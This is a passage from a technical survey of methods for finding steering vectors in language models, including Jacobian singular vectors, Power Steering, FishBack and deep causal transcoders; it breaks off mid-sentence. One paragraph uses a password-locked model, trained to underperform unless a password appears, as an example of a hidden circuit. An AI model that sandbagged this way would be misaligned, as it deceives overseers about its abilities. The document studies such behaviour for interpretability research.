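Ayyub and Strand estimate that the computation takes roughly 15 forward passes per layer pair, or five rounds of three passes each. Every vector in the block needs its own products, so they seem to count work on the whole block as one pass. Either way, the computation is fast enough to try every pair of layers instead of choosing one in advance. A model with 28 layers, such as Qwen3-1.7B, has $28 \times 27/2 = 378$ pairs. For the larger Qwen3-8B, computing the top 12 vectors for every pair took about half an hour on eight A100 GPUs, using a single prompt.

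The full map would include thousands of sets of completions, too many to read. The experimenter therefore measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without each vector, and generated text for a layer pair only when at least one of its vectors exceeded a threshold. This helped, but some vectors with a large divergence changed only the formatting, or produced one nonsensical token followed by the usual answer.

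Lower-ranked singular vectors sometimes changed the predictions more than the top one did, so the singular values were not a reliable guide to a vector's effect. Beyond about the fifth vector, the singular values were close together, which makes the individual vectors noisy, but some of these vectors still steered the model. The map covered only one sign of each vector, so it may have missed behaviours that appear with the opposite sign.

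The top vector for a given source layer depended little on the target layer. At one source layer in Qwen3-8B, the top vectors for two target layers eight layers apart had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Different source layers had different top vectors, even when those vectors changed the same behaviour. A vector that works at one layer is therefore not simply carried unchanged through the residual stream to the next.

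These results seem to conflict with Mack's failed trial on Qwen-1.8B, in which the equivalent vectors had no interesting effect at any length. In Ayyub and Strand's benchmark on Qwen3-14B, Power Steering came close to MELBO. Mack looked at only the first few vectors for one prompt on a much older model, whereas Ayyub and Strand could search far more widely. That might explain the difference, but nobody seems to have rerun Mack's trial with the newer procedure. Either way, the more systematic evidence counts against his conclusion that full gradient ascent is necessary.

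### Jacobian directions in image generators

Before the idea was used on language models, Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2018) applied it in *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement* to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a random vector $z$ into an image. They showed that the right singular vectors of the generator's Jacobian are the directions in which a tiny change to $z$ changes the image fastest. Because the corresponding changes to the image are orthogonal, they hoped that each direction would control a separate attribute.

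In a GAN trained on faces, the first two singular vectors at one starting image changed hair length and the way the face was turned, the next shortened the fringe, and the two after that changed the background colour. These effects held only near the starting point. To move further, Ramesh and colleagues took a small step along the chosen singular vector, computed the Jacobian at the new point, and repeated the process, reversing the new vector if it pointed backwards. In a GAN trained on pictures of bedrooms, following the resulting curved path smoothly moved the camera without changing the contents of the room.

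The curved paths suggest that a singular vector may not work as a fixed steering vector. The effect of the top direction also varied from image to image. For four different starting faces, the path along the top direction changed the angle of the head, the gender, the hair length and the hair colour, respectively. Ramesh and colleagues therefore added a term to the GAN's training that pushes the leading singular vectors to line up with fixed coordinates of $z$. Someone studying a finished language model can't do this, so they have to check whether a vector from one prompt has the same effect on another.

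JIVE uses the same directions to get more varied images from one text prompt. It picks a random direction among the right singular vectors with the largest singular values and nudges the generator's starting noise along it. On a standard set of prompts, this raised a content-diversity score from 3.76 to 5.14, but image quality, measured by a predicted human-preference score, fell from 28.7 to 25.6.

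### The Local Interaction Basis

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) ran the first extensive test of Jacobian singular vectors on language models, with largely negative results. They wanted to rewrite all of a network's activations in new coordinates, rather than find steering vectors. Each coordinate was meant to represent one feature, and each feature was meant to affect only a few features in the next layer.

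The method starts with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the orthogonal directions along which the activations vary most over a dataset. It drops directions with almost no variation and rescales the others to have equal variance. It then stacks the Jacobians to the next layer for every data point, takes the right singular vectors of the stack as the new coordinates, and drops those that hardly affect the next layer. The method works backwards through the network, starting at the output.

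The rescaling changes what counts as a small perturbation. MELBO and Power Steering measure the length of $\theta$ in the raw activations. After rescaling, a step of length 1 is one standard deviation in real data, so a direction along which activations rarely move gets less weight or none. Mack and Turner hoped to find such rarely used directions, so a poor result for this basis doesn't mean their kind of search would fail.

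The method had some success on small networks. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five transformers to add numbers modulo 113. Across the five middle layers, they counted about 14 directions irrelevant to the output in the PCA basis and 3 in the basis their method found. But the new directions were not clearly easier to interpret. The best result came from a small image classifier, where a single direction in each layer accounted for nearly all of the network's ability to tell animals from vehicles. When they set this direction to its average value for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that they had understood what it does.

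Bushnaq and colleagues then tried GPT-2 small, which has 85 million parameters, and a 1-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions mostly encoded a token's position in the text, which explained about 97% of their variance. A random selection of the other directions had no clear meaning, and plain PCA gave very similar results. In both bases, they could remove 80–95% of the connections between features in neighbouring layers before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis had only a slight and noisy advantage. It did better on the smaller model, but they judged that even the same improvement on GPT-2 small would not have met their goals.

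They suspect that a basis has too few directions to represent a language model's features, which may be in superposition. This would be a serious problem for a method that tries to account for everything in a layer, but less so for Power Steering, which needs only a few of its vectors to produce recognisable behaviour. Superposition would also help explain why a single singular vector can mix several features.

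### Measuring the effect on the model's predictions

So far, we have measured the size of an effect by the Euclidean length of the change in activations. But some small changes affect the model's predictions far more than some large ones, which can have almost no effect. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token predictions before and after the perturbation.

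A transformer computes its predictions by multiplying the final activations by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. Let $H$ be the covariance of these rows, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives to the tokens. For a small change $\delta$ in the final activations, the divergence is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$. $H$ is the Fisher information, which measures how quickly a probability distribution changes as its parameters change. Substituting $\delta = J\theta$, with the final layer as the target layer, gives

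$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta^\top G\,\theta, \qquad G = J^\top H J .$$

Wang and colleagues call $G$ the pullback Fisher metric, because it carries a measure of distance between predictions back to the source layer.

To find the small perturbation that changes the predictions most, one would use the top eigenvector of $G$ in place of that of $J^\top J$. Power iteration still works, with a multiplication by $H$ between the two products. The answer can be very different. In the $2 \times 2$ example, suppose the predictions depend only on the second target coordinate, so that

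$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad G = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The best direction is now $(0, 1)$ instead of $(0.851, 0.526)$.

FishBack itself solves a different problem, and it needs labels. It starts from a known concept, such as the difference between "run" and "runs", and looks for the perturbation that shifts the concept by a set amount $\rho$ while changing the predictions as little as possible. If $q$ is the source-layer direction in which the concept score rises fastest, the solution is

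$$\theta = \frac{\rho}{q^\top G^{\dagger} q}\, G^{\dagger} q,$$

where $G^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $G$. A pseudoinverse shrinks components along directions with large eigenvalues, so the method avoids directions with a strong overall effect where it can. The unsupervised search looks for just those directions.

Wang and colleagues tested FishBack on three kinds of verb ending. They changed the concept by the same amount with each method and measured how much the probabilities of unrelated tokens moved. In the median case, a version that weighted all directions equally caused 1.3 times as much unwanted change as FishBack in GPT-2 small, 1.8 times as much in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times as much in Qwen3-8B. CAA caused 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as FishBack, but it caused less in around 30% of cases. So the choice of metric matters in practice, at least for these narrow grammatical concepts.

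An unsupervised search need not always measure a perturbation by its effect on the predictions, because $G$ covers only the next token. A perturbation that changes the model's plan for the rest of its answer may leave the next-token prediction unchanged, and $G$ would then measure no effect. Mack and Turner chose an intermediate target layer partly to catch such changes.

### The Jacobian lens

A Jacobian computed on one prompt mixes what a direction generally does with what it happens to do in that context. In 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which separates these by averaging. For each layer $\ell$ it computes

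$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

The average runs over the positions $t$ of the perturbation, the positions $t'$ of the effect (the same token or any later one), and 1,000 prompts that resemble the training data. This gives one square matrix $J_\ell$ per layer. Multiplying a layer's activations by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words, roughly those that the activations make the model more likely to output, immediately or later.

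Averaging Jacobians across contexts can find different directions from stacking them, as Bushnaq and colleagues did. Suppose a direction changes some target coordinate by $+5$ in one context and by $-5$ in another. Its average effect is zero, so it does not show up in the averaged Jacobian. In the stacked matrix its mean squared effect is 25, so it ranks highly. Averaging therefore suits finding vectors that have the same effect in every context, but it hides directions whose strong effects depend on context.

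The experiments used mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the experimenters asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the vector representing each item into a part built from a few of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Swapping one item's lens part for another's brought the new item into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders. The lens part should have some advantage, because the lens's directions are chosen for their effect on output words. Still, the size of the gap shows that a component's variance is a poor guide to its causal effect. The lens was of little use in roughly the first third of the model, where its word lists were mostly noise.

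The lens reads off one direction per word without using singular vectors, but in a separate, unfinished analysis, a researcher looked for the strongest directions of an averaged Jacobian in Gemma-4-31B. When the researcher measured the effect by the length of the change in the final activations, a few directions seemed to dominate, but steering along them did very little. The model's last normalisation step shrinks some coordinates about 30 times more than others, and these directions lay along the heavily shrunk ones. Measuring the change in the raw token scores instead removed these misleading directions. In early layers, though, the top directions by this measure only slightly shifted the scores of a huge number of rare tokens.

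The researcher therefore weighted the change in scores by the model's own predictions, which amounts to using the square root of the local Kullback–Leibler divergence. Singular vectors no longer solve the averaged problem exactly, but optimisation from three different starting points nearly always led to the same directions. At layer 30, adding the strongest direction made the text more British, more personal and more like a story, and subtracting it made the text sound like business writing. The characters and settings also changed. The researcher thinks the direction tracks what kind of document the model is in. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because only two directions are described in detail and the labels are based on one person's reading of the samples.

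### How linear the layers are

All of these methods assume that a Jacobian computed at one point still describes the network some distance away. Skifstad, Yang and Chou tested part of this assumption in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026). For each layer of Gemma-2-2B, they computed that layer's Jacobian at 50 inputs and scored pairs of these Jacobians from 0 to 1 by how well their dominant output directions agree. For unrelated inputs, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about the same concept, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers.

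The score compares left singular vectors, which are the matrices' output directions. A steering vector is a right singular vector, which is an input direction, and the score doesn't measure whether those agree. Two rank-one matrices with the same output direction would score a perfect 1 even if their input directions were orthogonal. The comparison also covers only one layer and the last token, whereas the search spans many layers, usually including the middle ones where agreement was weakest.

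Skifstad and colleagues built a steering method from Jacobians computed once, at average activations, and reused them for every input. On Gemma-2-2B, it cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.2%, though perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under another model, rose from 9.0 to 12.3. A fixed linear model was evidently good enough for this purpose. However, their method remeasures the activations at every layer and corrects for errors, which a fixed vector added at one layer cannot do.

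Activation plateaus suggest a limit to the linear approximation, because the derivatives inside a plateau are small and carry little information about what lies beyond its edge. A perturbation may have to cross that edge to change the model's behaviour. Power Steering's success shows that the most sensitive directions at the centre often lead to interesting behaviour anyway, but it doesn't show that the response stays linear. One remedy is to take short steps and recompute the Jacobian after each, as Ramesh and colleagues did. FishBack also takes several steps, but on the 8B models it saves computation by using the same Jacobian throughout.

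### The detached Jacobian

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, uses "locally linear" in another sense. He computes what he calls a detached Jacobian, which is the derivative of the network with certain parts frozen at the values they take for one input. The frozen parts are the divisor in each normalisation step, the nonlinear factor in each activation function, and the attention weights. What remains is linear in the input embeddings $x_i$, the vectors that stand for the input tokens, so

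$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+} x_i$$

rebuilds the model's final activation vector $y$ almost exactly. The relative error was around $10^{-6}$ in models from several families. The ordinary Jacobian doesn't rebuild the output in this way.

Rebuilding an output and predicting how it will change can require different derivatives. For example, the activation function Swish is $f(x) = x\,s(x)$, where $s$ is the sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1. At $x = 2$, $s(x) = 0.881$ and $f(x) = 1.762$. Treating $s$ as a constant gives a detached derivative of 0.881, and multiplying this by $x$ rebuilds the output exactly. The ordinary derivative also counts the change in $s$ and comes to 1.091, which would rebuild the output as 2.18. But when $x$ increases to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109, as the ordinary derivative predicts. The detached derivative predicts a rise of 0.088, about a fifth too little.

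Normalisation can make the gap much wider. Doubling a vector before a normalisation step leaves the result unchanged, so the ordinary derivative in that direction is zero. The detached derivative treats the divisor as a constant, so it predicts that the output will double.

Golden states that the reconstruction holds only at the exact input. The singular vectors of a detached Jacobian can still help explain a particular prediction. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading output directions corresponded to likely next words such as "most". But these vectors decompose the output the model already produces. A small perturbation along a direction that contributes a lot to that output won't necessarily change it much, so a search for sensitive directions needs the ordinary Jacobian.

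## Fitting a shallow network to the effect of many perturbations

A Jacobian replaces the layers between source and target with a single matrix. In late 2024, Mack and Turner proposed replacing them with a small nonlinear network with one hidden layer, which they named a deep causal transcoder (DCT). Each hidden unit responds to one direction at the source layer and shifts the target-layer activations along another. Fitting the network therefore gives many candidate steering vectors at once, and a prediction of each one's downstream effect.

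Transcoding means working out how features at one layer connect to features at a later one. Mack and Turner call their version causal because they fit it to the effects of perturbations that they add themselves, whether or not the model uses those directions at that layer when it processes ordinary text. It is deep because the two layers are usually about ten or more apart.

### The shallow-circuit model

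From here on, $\theta$ has length 1, so the perturbation is $R\theta$. Mack and Turner assume that its effect has the form

$$\Delta(R\theta) = \sum_{\ell} f_\ell\big(\langle v_\ell, \theta\rangle\big)\, u_\ell + \epsilon(\theta).$$

The $v_\ell$ are input directions at the source layer and the $u_\ell$ are output directions at the target layer. The dot product $\langle v_\ell, \theta\rangle$ measures how far $\theta$ points along $v_\ell$. Each $f_\ell$ is a gate that depends only on this dot product. A gate might stay close to zero until $\theta$ has a large component along $v_\ell$ and then rise steeply. The error $\epsilon(\theta)$ covers whatever doesn't fit this pattern.

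In this formula, $\Delta$ is the change averaged over all token positions and prompts, whereas MELBO measures the length of each change and then combines the lengths. If a perturbation moves one token's activations by $(3, 0)$ and another's by $(-3, 0)$, MELBO counts both changes, but their average is zero. Mack expects averaging to give vectors that generalise slightly better but are less varied. He has not compared the two methods systematically.

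Mack and Turner expect a sum of this kind because they guess that many high-level behaviours come from circuits with only two steps, which may be many layers apart. For example, developers train a password-locked model to do badly at some task unless the prompt contains a password. One component of the model might write "no password here" to the residual stream. Several layers later, another component might read this and, if the signal is strong enough, write "suppress the skill". If both steps happen between the source and target layers, the circuit adds one term to the sum. These circuits are hypothetical, and Mack and Turner have not traced them in a real model.

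The model also assumes that the effects of important features persist through the layers and the effects of unimportant features fade. A layer may compute many intermediate quantities that no later layer uses, and measuring the effect after ten layers should filter most of them out. A long stretch of layers is also more likely to contain both the start and the end of a circuit. But the stretch can be too long, because more layers take more computation, later layers may erase or reuse directions in the residual stream, and a computation with many dependent steps won't fit a sum of one-step gates, so it ends up in $\epsilon$.

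Part of the downstream change is $R\theta$ itself, which the residual stream carries forward unchanged. A small number of input-output pairs can't fit this part well, because reproducing it would take as many pairs as the stream has dimensions. However, $R\theta$ is linear in $\theta$, so it contributes to the first derivatives of $\Delta$ but not to higher ones.

MELBO assumes only that directions with large downstream effects are meaningful, while the DCT also assumes that the particular change each direction causes is meaningful. If so, the output directions are useful too, for example for directional ablation at the target layer. The evidence for this added assumption is indirect, because Mack and Turner judge a DCT by how its directions affect the model's behaviour. They leave to future work evaluating the DCT by how accurately it reconstructs the derivatives of $\Delta$.

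### Why overlapping features defeat singular vectors

Suppose that two features have input directions $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, which are 53° apart. Both have strength 1, and their output directions $u_1$ and $u_2$ are orthogonal unit vectors. If the gates are linear, the Jacobian is $J = u_1 v_1^\top + u_2 v_2^\top$, and

$$J^\top J = v_1 v_1^\top + v_2 v_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

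The eigenvalues of this matrix are 1.6 and 0.4. The top right singular vector is $(0.894, 0.447)$, which lies halfway between the two features, 26.6° from each. The second is $(0.447, -0.894)$, which is not a feature either.

The top singular vector correctly solves the original search problem. A perturbation of length 1 along it changes the target layer by 1.26, compared with 1.17 along $v_1$, because it activates both features at 89% of their full strength. So a direction can have the largest downstream effect without being one of the network's features.

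Nor could any other method recover the features from $J$ alone. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two singular vectors, the same matrix is also

$$J = 1.26\,\frac{u_1 + u_2}{\sqrt 2}\,w_1^\top + 0.63\,\frac{u_1 - u_2}{\sqrt 2}\,w_2^\top .$$

Both sums give the same $J$, so we can't tell from $J$ which pairs the network uses. The singular vectors are the only possible answer if the true input directions are orthogonal to each other, the true output directions are too, and no two strengths are equal.

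Mack and Turner offer this as one explanation for the poor results that Bushnaq and colleagues had with Jacobians in language models. They also note that the earlier study used Jacobians between neighbouring layers. One of its authors replied that the team had also tried Jacobians from every layer to the final layer, with little change in the results. This makes the short distance between layers a less likely explanation, but it doesn't establish that overlap was the cause.

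### A loss over all the derivatives

To fit the shallow network, Mack and Turner give every hidden unit the same activation function $\sigma$ and a strength $\alpha_\ell \ge 0$:

$$\hat\Delta(\theta) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \alpha_\ell\, \sigma\big(\langle v_\ell, \theta\rangle\big)\, u_\ell .$$

All the $u_\ell$ and $v_\ell$ have length 1. These are now the fitted directions, which one hopes will match the true ones.

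Fitting the shallow network to the measured effects of random perturbations, by minimising the prediction error, would take a very large number of samples to learn much about any one gate. A random $\theta$ is nearly orthogonal to any given $v_\ell$, so it barely activates any particular gate.

Since the real network is available, its derivatives can replace the samples. Let $T^{(k)}$ be the array of all $k$-th derivatives of $\Delta$ at zero. $T^{(1)}$ is the Jacobian, a matrix. $T^{(2)}$ is the Hessian tensor, a three-dimensional array with one axis for the output and two for the inputs. If $\hat T^{(k)}$ is the corresponding array for the shallow network, the loss is

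$$\mathcal L = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k!}\,\big\lVert R^k\, T^{(k)} - \hat T^{(k)} \big\rVert^2 ,$$

where the squared norm is the sum of all the squared entries. The factor $R^k$ appears because the network has to imitate $\Delta(R\theta)$ rather than $\Delta(\theta)$.

The derivatives of the shallow network are simple. Each one is

$$\hat T^{(k)} = \sigma^{(k)}(0) \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\; u_\ell \otimes v_\ell \otimes \dots \otimes v_\ell ,$$

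with $k$ copies of $v_\ell$, where $\otimes$ is the outer product. The choice of $\sigma$ therefore decides which derivatives the network can match. Mack and Turner tried three.

| $\sigma(x)$ | Nonzero derivatives at zero | What the loss amounts to | Do the directions depend on $R$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | First | Factorising the Jacobian | No |
| $x^2$ | Second | Decomposing the Hessian tensor | No |
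| $e^x - 1$ | All, each equal to 1 | Matching every derivative together | Yes |

In the linear and quadratic cases, only one term of the loss depends on the fitted network. Changing $R$ multiplies that term's target by a constant, which the strengths can absorb. In the exponential case, $R$ sets the relative weights of the terms. Relative to the Jacobian's term, the second derivatives have weight $R^2/2$ and the third derivatives $R^4/6$. At $R = 0.5$ these weights are 0.125 and 0.01, so the fit is close to the linear one and has the same trouble with overlapping features. At $R = 2$ they are 2 and 2.7, and at much larger values of $R$ the fit would depend mainly on high-order derivatives, which Mack and Turner expect to be noisy. Their calibration procedure chooses a value in between.

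### The linear case

With orthogonal directions, the linear DCT is the singular value decomposition of the Jacobian. Mack and Turner also use an approximation that takes less compute. They multiply the target-layer change by a random matrix with 32 rows and compute the Jacobian of the resulting 32 numbers, which needs 32 backward passes instead of one for each dimension of the target layer. The right singular vectors of this small Jacobian become the input directions, and multiplying each by the full Jacobian gives its output direction. This version gives at most 32 informative input directions, so it can't find a large number of features, but it quickly provides a starting point for the other two.

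### The quadratic case

The second derivatives contain information about overlapping features that the Jacobian lacks. Return to the two features, but suppose that each gate squares its input:

$$\Delta(\theta) = \langle v_1,\theta\rangle^2\, u_1 + \langle v_2,\theta\rangle^2\, u_2 .$$

Apart from a factor of 2, the second derivatives of the output along $u_1$ form the matrix $A = v_1 v_1^\top$, and those of the output along $u_1 + u_2$ form $B = v_1 v_1^\top + v_2 v_2^\top$. Then

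$$A B^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the eigenvectors of this matrix are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, exactly the two features. The output directions needn't be known in advance. Almost any two combinations of the outputs would do, because both matrices would be mixtures of $v_1v_1^\top$ and $v_2v_2^\top$.

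This is Jennrich's algorithm, also known as simultaneous diagonalisation. According to *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings* (2024), it works for generic $n \times n \times n$ tensors made of up to $n$ factors, where a factor is one term $u \otimes v \otimes v$ or its equivalent. Sharan and Valiant (2017) point out in *Guaranteed Tensor Decomposition via Orthogonalized Alternating Least Squares* that it is extremely sensitive to noise. A real network has an error term $\epsilon$, so we need a method that tolerates noise better.

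The usual practical method is alternating least squares (ALS). It keeps three sets of directions, one for each axis of the tensor. It holds two sets fixed, solves for the third by ordinary least squares, and then moves on to the next set. ALS often fails when some factors are much stronger than others, because several estimates converge to the same strong factor. Mack and Turner had a similar problem with a language model, where ALS often collapsed to a few uninteresting directions.

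Sharan and Valiant fix this by making the current estimates orthogonal at the start of every round. The update that follows can change the angles between the estimates, so the final directions don't have to be orthogonal. In tests on synthetic tensors with 30 random factors in 100 dimensions, this version recovered all the factors in almost every setting, whereas standard ALS missed many when the factors had uneven strengths.

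Mack and Turner's version uses the same input directions for both input axes, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter and the Hessian is symmetric in them. Each round has three steps:

1. Orthogonalise the input directions $v_\ell$.
2. Replace $u_\ell$ with $T^{(2)}(\cdot, v_\ell, v_\ell)$ and $v_\ell$ with $T^{(2)}(u_\ell, v_\ell, \cdot)$.
3. Rescale all of them to length 1.

Here $T^{(2)}(\cdot, v, v)$ is the vector obtained by multiplying the tensor by $v$ along both input axes, and $T^{(2)}(u, v, \cdot)$ is defined similarly. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, the full tensor would have about 69 billion entries, but automatic differentiation computes these products without storing it. Each product takes more computation than an ordinary gradient. For example, updating $u_\ell$ requires differentiating twice, which roughly doubles the number of layers that must run sequentially.

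The Hessian determines the two example features uniquely, but this algorithm doesn't find them. It converges to $(0.894, 0.447)$ and $(0.447, -0.894)$, the same two directions that the singular value decomposition gives, because the features overlap too much. When two equally strong features have orthogonal outputs, the first estimate ends up halfway between them if the cosine between their inputs is above 0.5, and here it is 0.6. If the cosine is 0.2, the first estimate ends up about half a degree from one feature and the second almost exactly on the other. Random directions in thousands of dimensions overlap far less than that, but features for related concepts may not.

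### Deriving the exponential objective

For the exponential network, every $\sigma^{(k)}(0)$ is 1. Expanding one squared norm in the loss gives

$$\lVert R^k T^{(k)}\rVert^2 - 2\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, R^k\, T^{(k)}(u_\ell, v_\ell, \dots, v_\ell) + \sum_{\ell,\ell'} \alpha_\ell\alpha_{\ell'} \langle u_\ell, u_{\ell'}\rangle \langle v_\ell, v_{\ell'}\rangle^k .$$

The first term doesn't depend on the fitted directions or strengths. In the second, $T^{(k)}(u_\ell, v_\ell, \dots, v_\ell)$ is the $k$-th derivative of the change along $u_\ell$ as the perturbation grows along $v_\ell$. Dividing by $k!$ and adding up all the orders turns it into a Taylor series for the real network:

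$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{R^k}{k!}\, T^{(k)}(u_\ell, v_\ell, \dots, v_\ell) = \langle u_\ell, \Delta(R v_\ell)\rangle .$$

The third term is also a familiar series:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\langle v_\ell, v_{\ell'}\rangle^k}{k!} = e^{\langle v_\ell, v_{\ell'}\rangle} - 1 .$$

Dropping the constant and dividing by $-2$ turns the loss into an objective to maximise:

$$\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell \langle u_\ell, \Delta(R v_\ell)\rangle \;-\; \frac12 \sum_{\ell,\ell'} \alpha_\ell\alpha_{\ell'} \langle u_\ell, u_{\ell'}\rangle \big(e^{\langle v_\ell, v_{\ell'}\rangle} - 1\big).$$

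Mack and Turner call the first sum causal importance, which is high when perturbing along $v_\ell$ moves the target layer far along $u_\ell$. They call the second a similarity penalty, which is high when several pairs have similar inputs and similar outputs. The strengths belong in both sums, although Mack and Turner's formula omits them from the first. The second sum includes the terms with $\ell = \ell'$, which keep the strengths from growing without limit.

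The objective no longer contains any derivatives and depends only on the actual effect of a perturbation of length $R$. This partly answers one reader's worry that a method based on derivatives can only describe a network's local behaviour. The worry does apply to the linear and quadratic DCTs. The exponential objective measures the effect at a distance $R$ from the original activations, but its derivation requires the Taylor series of $\Delta$ to converge at that distance. If the series doesn't converge there, the objective is still easy to compute but no longer follows from the loss.

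With a single pair, the objective reduces to MELBO's. The penalty is then $\tfrac12(e-1)\alpha^2$. The best $u$ points along $\Delta(Rv)$, which makes the causal importance $\alpha\lVert\Delta(Rv)\rVert$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives $\alpha = \lVert\Delta(Rv)\rVert/(e-1)$, and what remains is

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta(Rv)\rVert^2}{2(e-1)} .$$

Maximising this over $v$ is the MELBO problem in its simplest form, with the averaged $\Delta$. Searching for the largest downstream change therefore also means searching for the single exponential unit that best approximates the network. Mack and Turner use this connection to explain why MELBO tends to find directions with one clear meaning. If the network is a sum of gated pairs, fitting one pair to it should pick out one of those pairs.

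The two overlapping features show when this explanation holds. If the gates are $f(x) = x^k$, the squared change is $1 + 0.36^k$ along $v_1$ and $2 \times 0.8^k$ along the mixture halfway between $v_1$ and $v_2$. The change is larger along the mixture for $k = 1$ (1.60 against 1.36) and $k = 2$ (1.28 against 1.13), but larger along $v_1$ for $k = 3$ (1.05 against 1.02) and every higher power. Pure features produce the larger change when gates are steep because a steep gate responds much less than proportionally to a perturbation that is only partly aligned with it. So the explanation depends on the network being strongly nonlinear at the chosen $R$.

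The exponential also determines the sign of each direction. Linear and quadratic DCTs don't, because reversing both $u$ and $v$ leaves a linear unit unchanged, and reversing $v$ alone leaves a quadratic one unchanged. An exponential unit with $\alpha = 1$ outputs 1.72 when $\theta = v$ and $-0.63$ when $\theta = -v$, so it responds more strongly to $v$ than to $-v$.

In Mack and Turner's own comparison, the exponential version performed better than the other two. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) also uses the exponential version of DCTs as one of its baselines.

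### Orthogonalised gradient iteration

Mack and Turner trained the exponential DCT with an algorithm they call orthogonalised gradient iteration (OGI), which they adapted from orthogonalised ALS.

1. Take starting values for the $m$ input and output directions from the Jacobian of the randomly projected change.
2. Orthogonalise the input directions. The first keeps its direction, and each later one loses its components along those before it.
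3. For each pair, compute the gradients of $\langle u_\ell, \Delta(Rv_\ell)\rangle$ with respect to $u_\ell$ and $v_\ell$. They are
$$G_{u_\ell} = \Delta(R v_\ell), \qquad G_{v_\ell} = R\, J(Rv_\ell)^\top u_\ell ,$$
where $J(Rv_\ell)$ is the Jacobian at the perturbed activations.
4. Replace $u_\ell$ with $G_{u_\ell}$ and $v_\ell$ with $G_{v_\ell}$.
5. Rescale every direction to length 1 and return to step 2. About ten rounds are usually enough.
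6. Keep the directions from the last round and solve for the strengths $\alpha$.

Step 4 discards the old direction completely, whereas ordinary gradient ascent would only move it a little towards the gradient. This makes sense because, as in MELBO, the gradient at a stationary point lies along the vector itself. When the two point the same way, replacing the vector with its rescaled gradient changes nothing. However, a stationary point isn't necessarily stable under such large steps, and Mack and Turner observed convergence but did not prove it.

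If $\Delta$ were exactly linear, step 3 would multiply each $v_\ell$ by $J$ to get its output direction, then multiply that by $J^\top$ to get the new input direction. OGI would then essentially be the block power iteration that Ayyub and Strand later used in Power Steering, except that OGI recomputes the Jacobian at each perturbed point. OGI also ends with an update instead of an orthogonalisation, so its final directions can overlap.

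OGI replaces the similarity penalty with orthogonalisation of the inputs, a cruder way of keeping the pairs distinct. Mack and Turner also tried orthogonalising the output directions, but this made training less stable and the results less interesting. They suspect that many source-layer directions lead to a smaller number of target-layer directions, in which case forcing the output directions to be orthogonal would be a mistake.

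How well OGI separates overlapping features depends on $R$. Suppose the network's real response to the two example features is

$$\Delta(R\theta) = \big(e^{R\langle v_1,\theta\rangle} - 1\big)u_1 + \big(e^{R\langle v_2,\theta\rangle} - 1\big)u_2 .$$

Applying the updates repeatedly to the first direction, which step 2 leaves alone, gives the following results.

| $R$ | Angle between the first direction and the nearest feature |
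|---|---|
| 1 | 26.6° (halfway between the two) |
| 2 | 26.6° (halfway between the two) |
| 3 | 5.7° |
| 5 | 0.9° |

Up to about $R = 2$, the algorithm finds the same mixture as the singular value decomposition. Above that, it moves towards one of the features, even though the features overlap too much for the quadratic algorithm to do so. The values of $R$ in the table apply only to this invented response. A real network can also start producing gibberish before its gates become steep enough.

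At $R = 1$, the real response in this example is an exponential DCT with two units, so the correct features would bring the loss to zero. OGI misses them because it leaves out the penalty. OGI is therefore a heuristic inspired by the loss, and it could return poor directions even if the shallow-circuit model were correct.

For the last step, write the causal importance of each pair as $b_\ell = \langle u_\ell, \Delta(Rv_\ell)\rangle$ and collect the penalties in a matrix with entries

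$$K_{\ell\ell'} = \langle u_\ell, u_{\ell'}\rangle\big(e^{\langle v_\ell, v_{\ell'}\rangle} - 1\big).$$

With the directions fixed, the objective is $b^\top\alpha - \tfrac12\alpha^\top K\alpha$. It is highest where $K\alpha = b$, so $\alpha = K^{-1}b$.

For example, suppose two pairs have causal importances 2 and 1, and the cosine is 0.5 both between their inputs and between their outputs. Solving for each pair's strength separately gives 1.16 and 0.58. Solving for both together gives 1.09 and 0.38, because each pair accounts for part of the other's effect. The model requires positive strengths, but this calculation doesn't guarantee them. If the second pair's causal importance were 0.2, its strength would be negative.

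### What it costs

A forward pass gives $\Delta(Rv_\ell)$, and a backward pass gives the gradient for $v_\ell$. Each pair therefore needs one backward pass per round, and ten rounds with 512 pairs need

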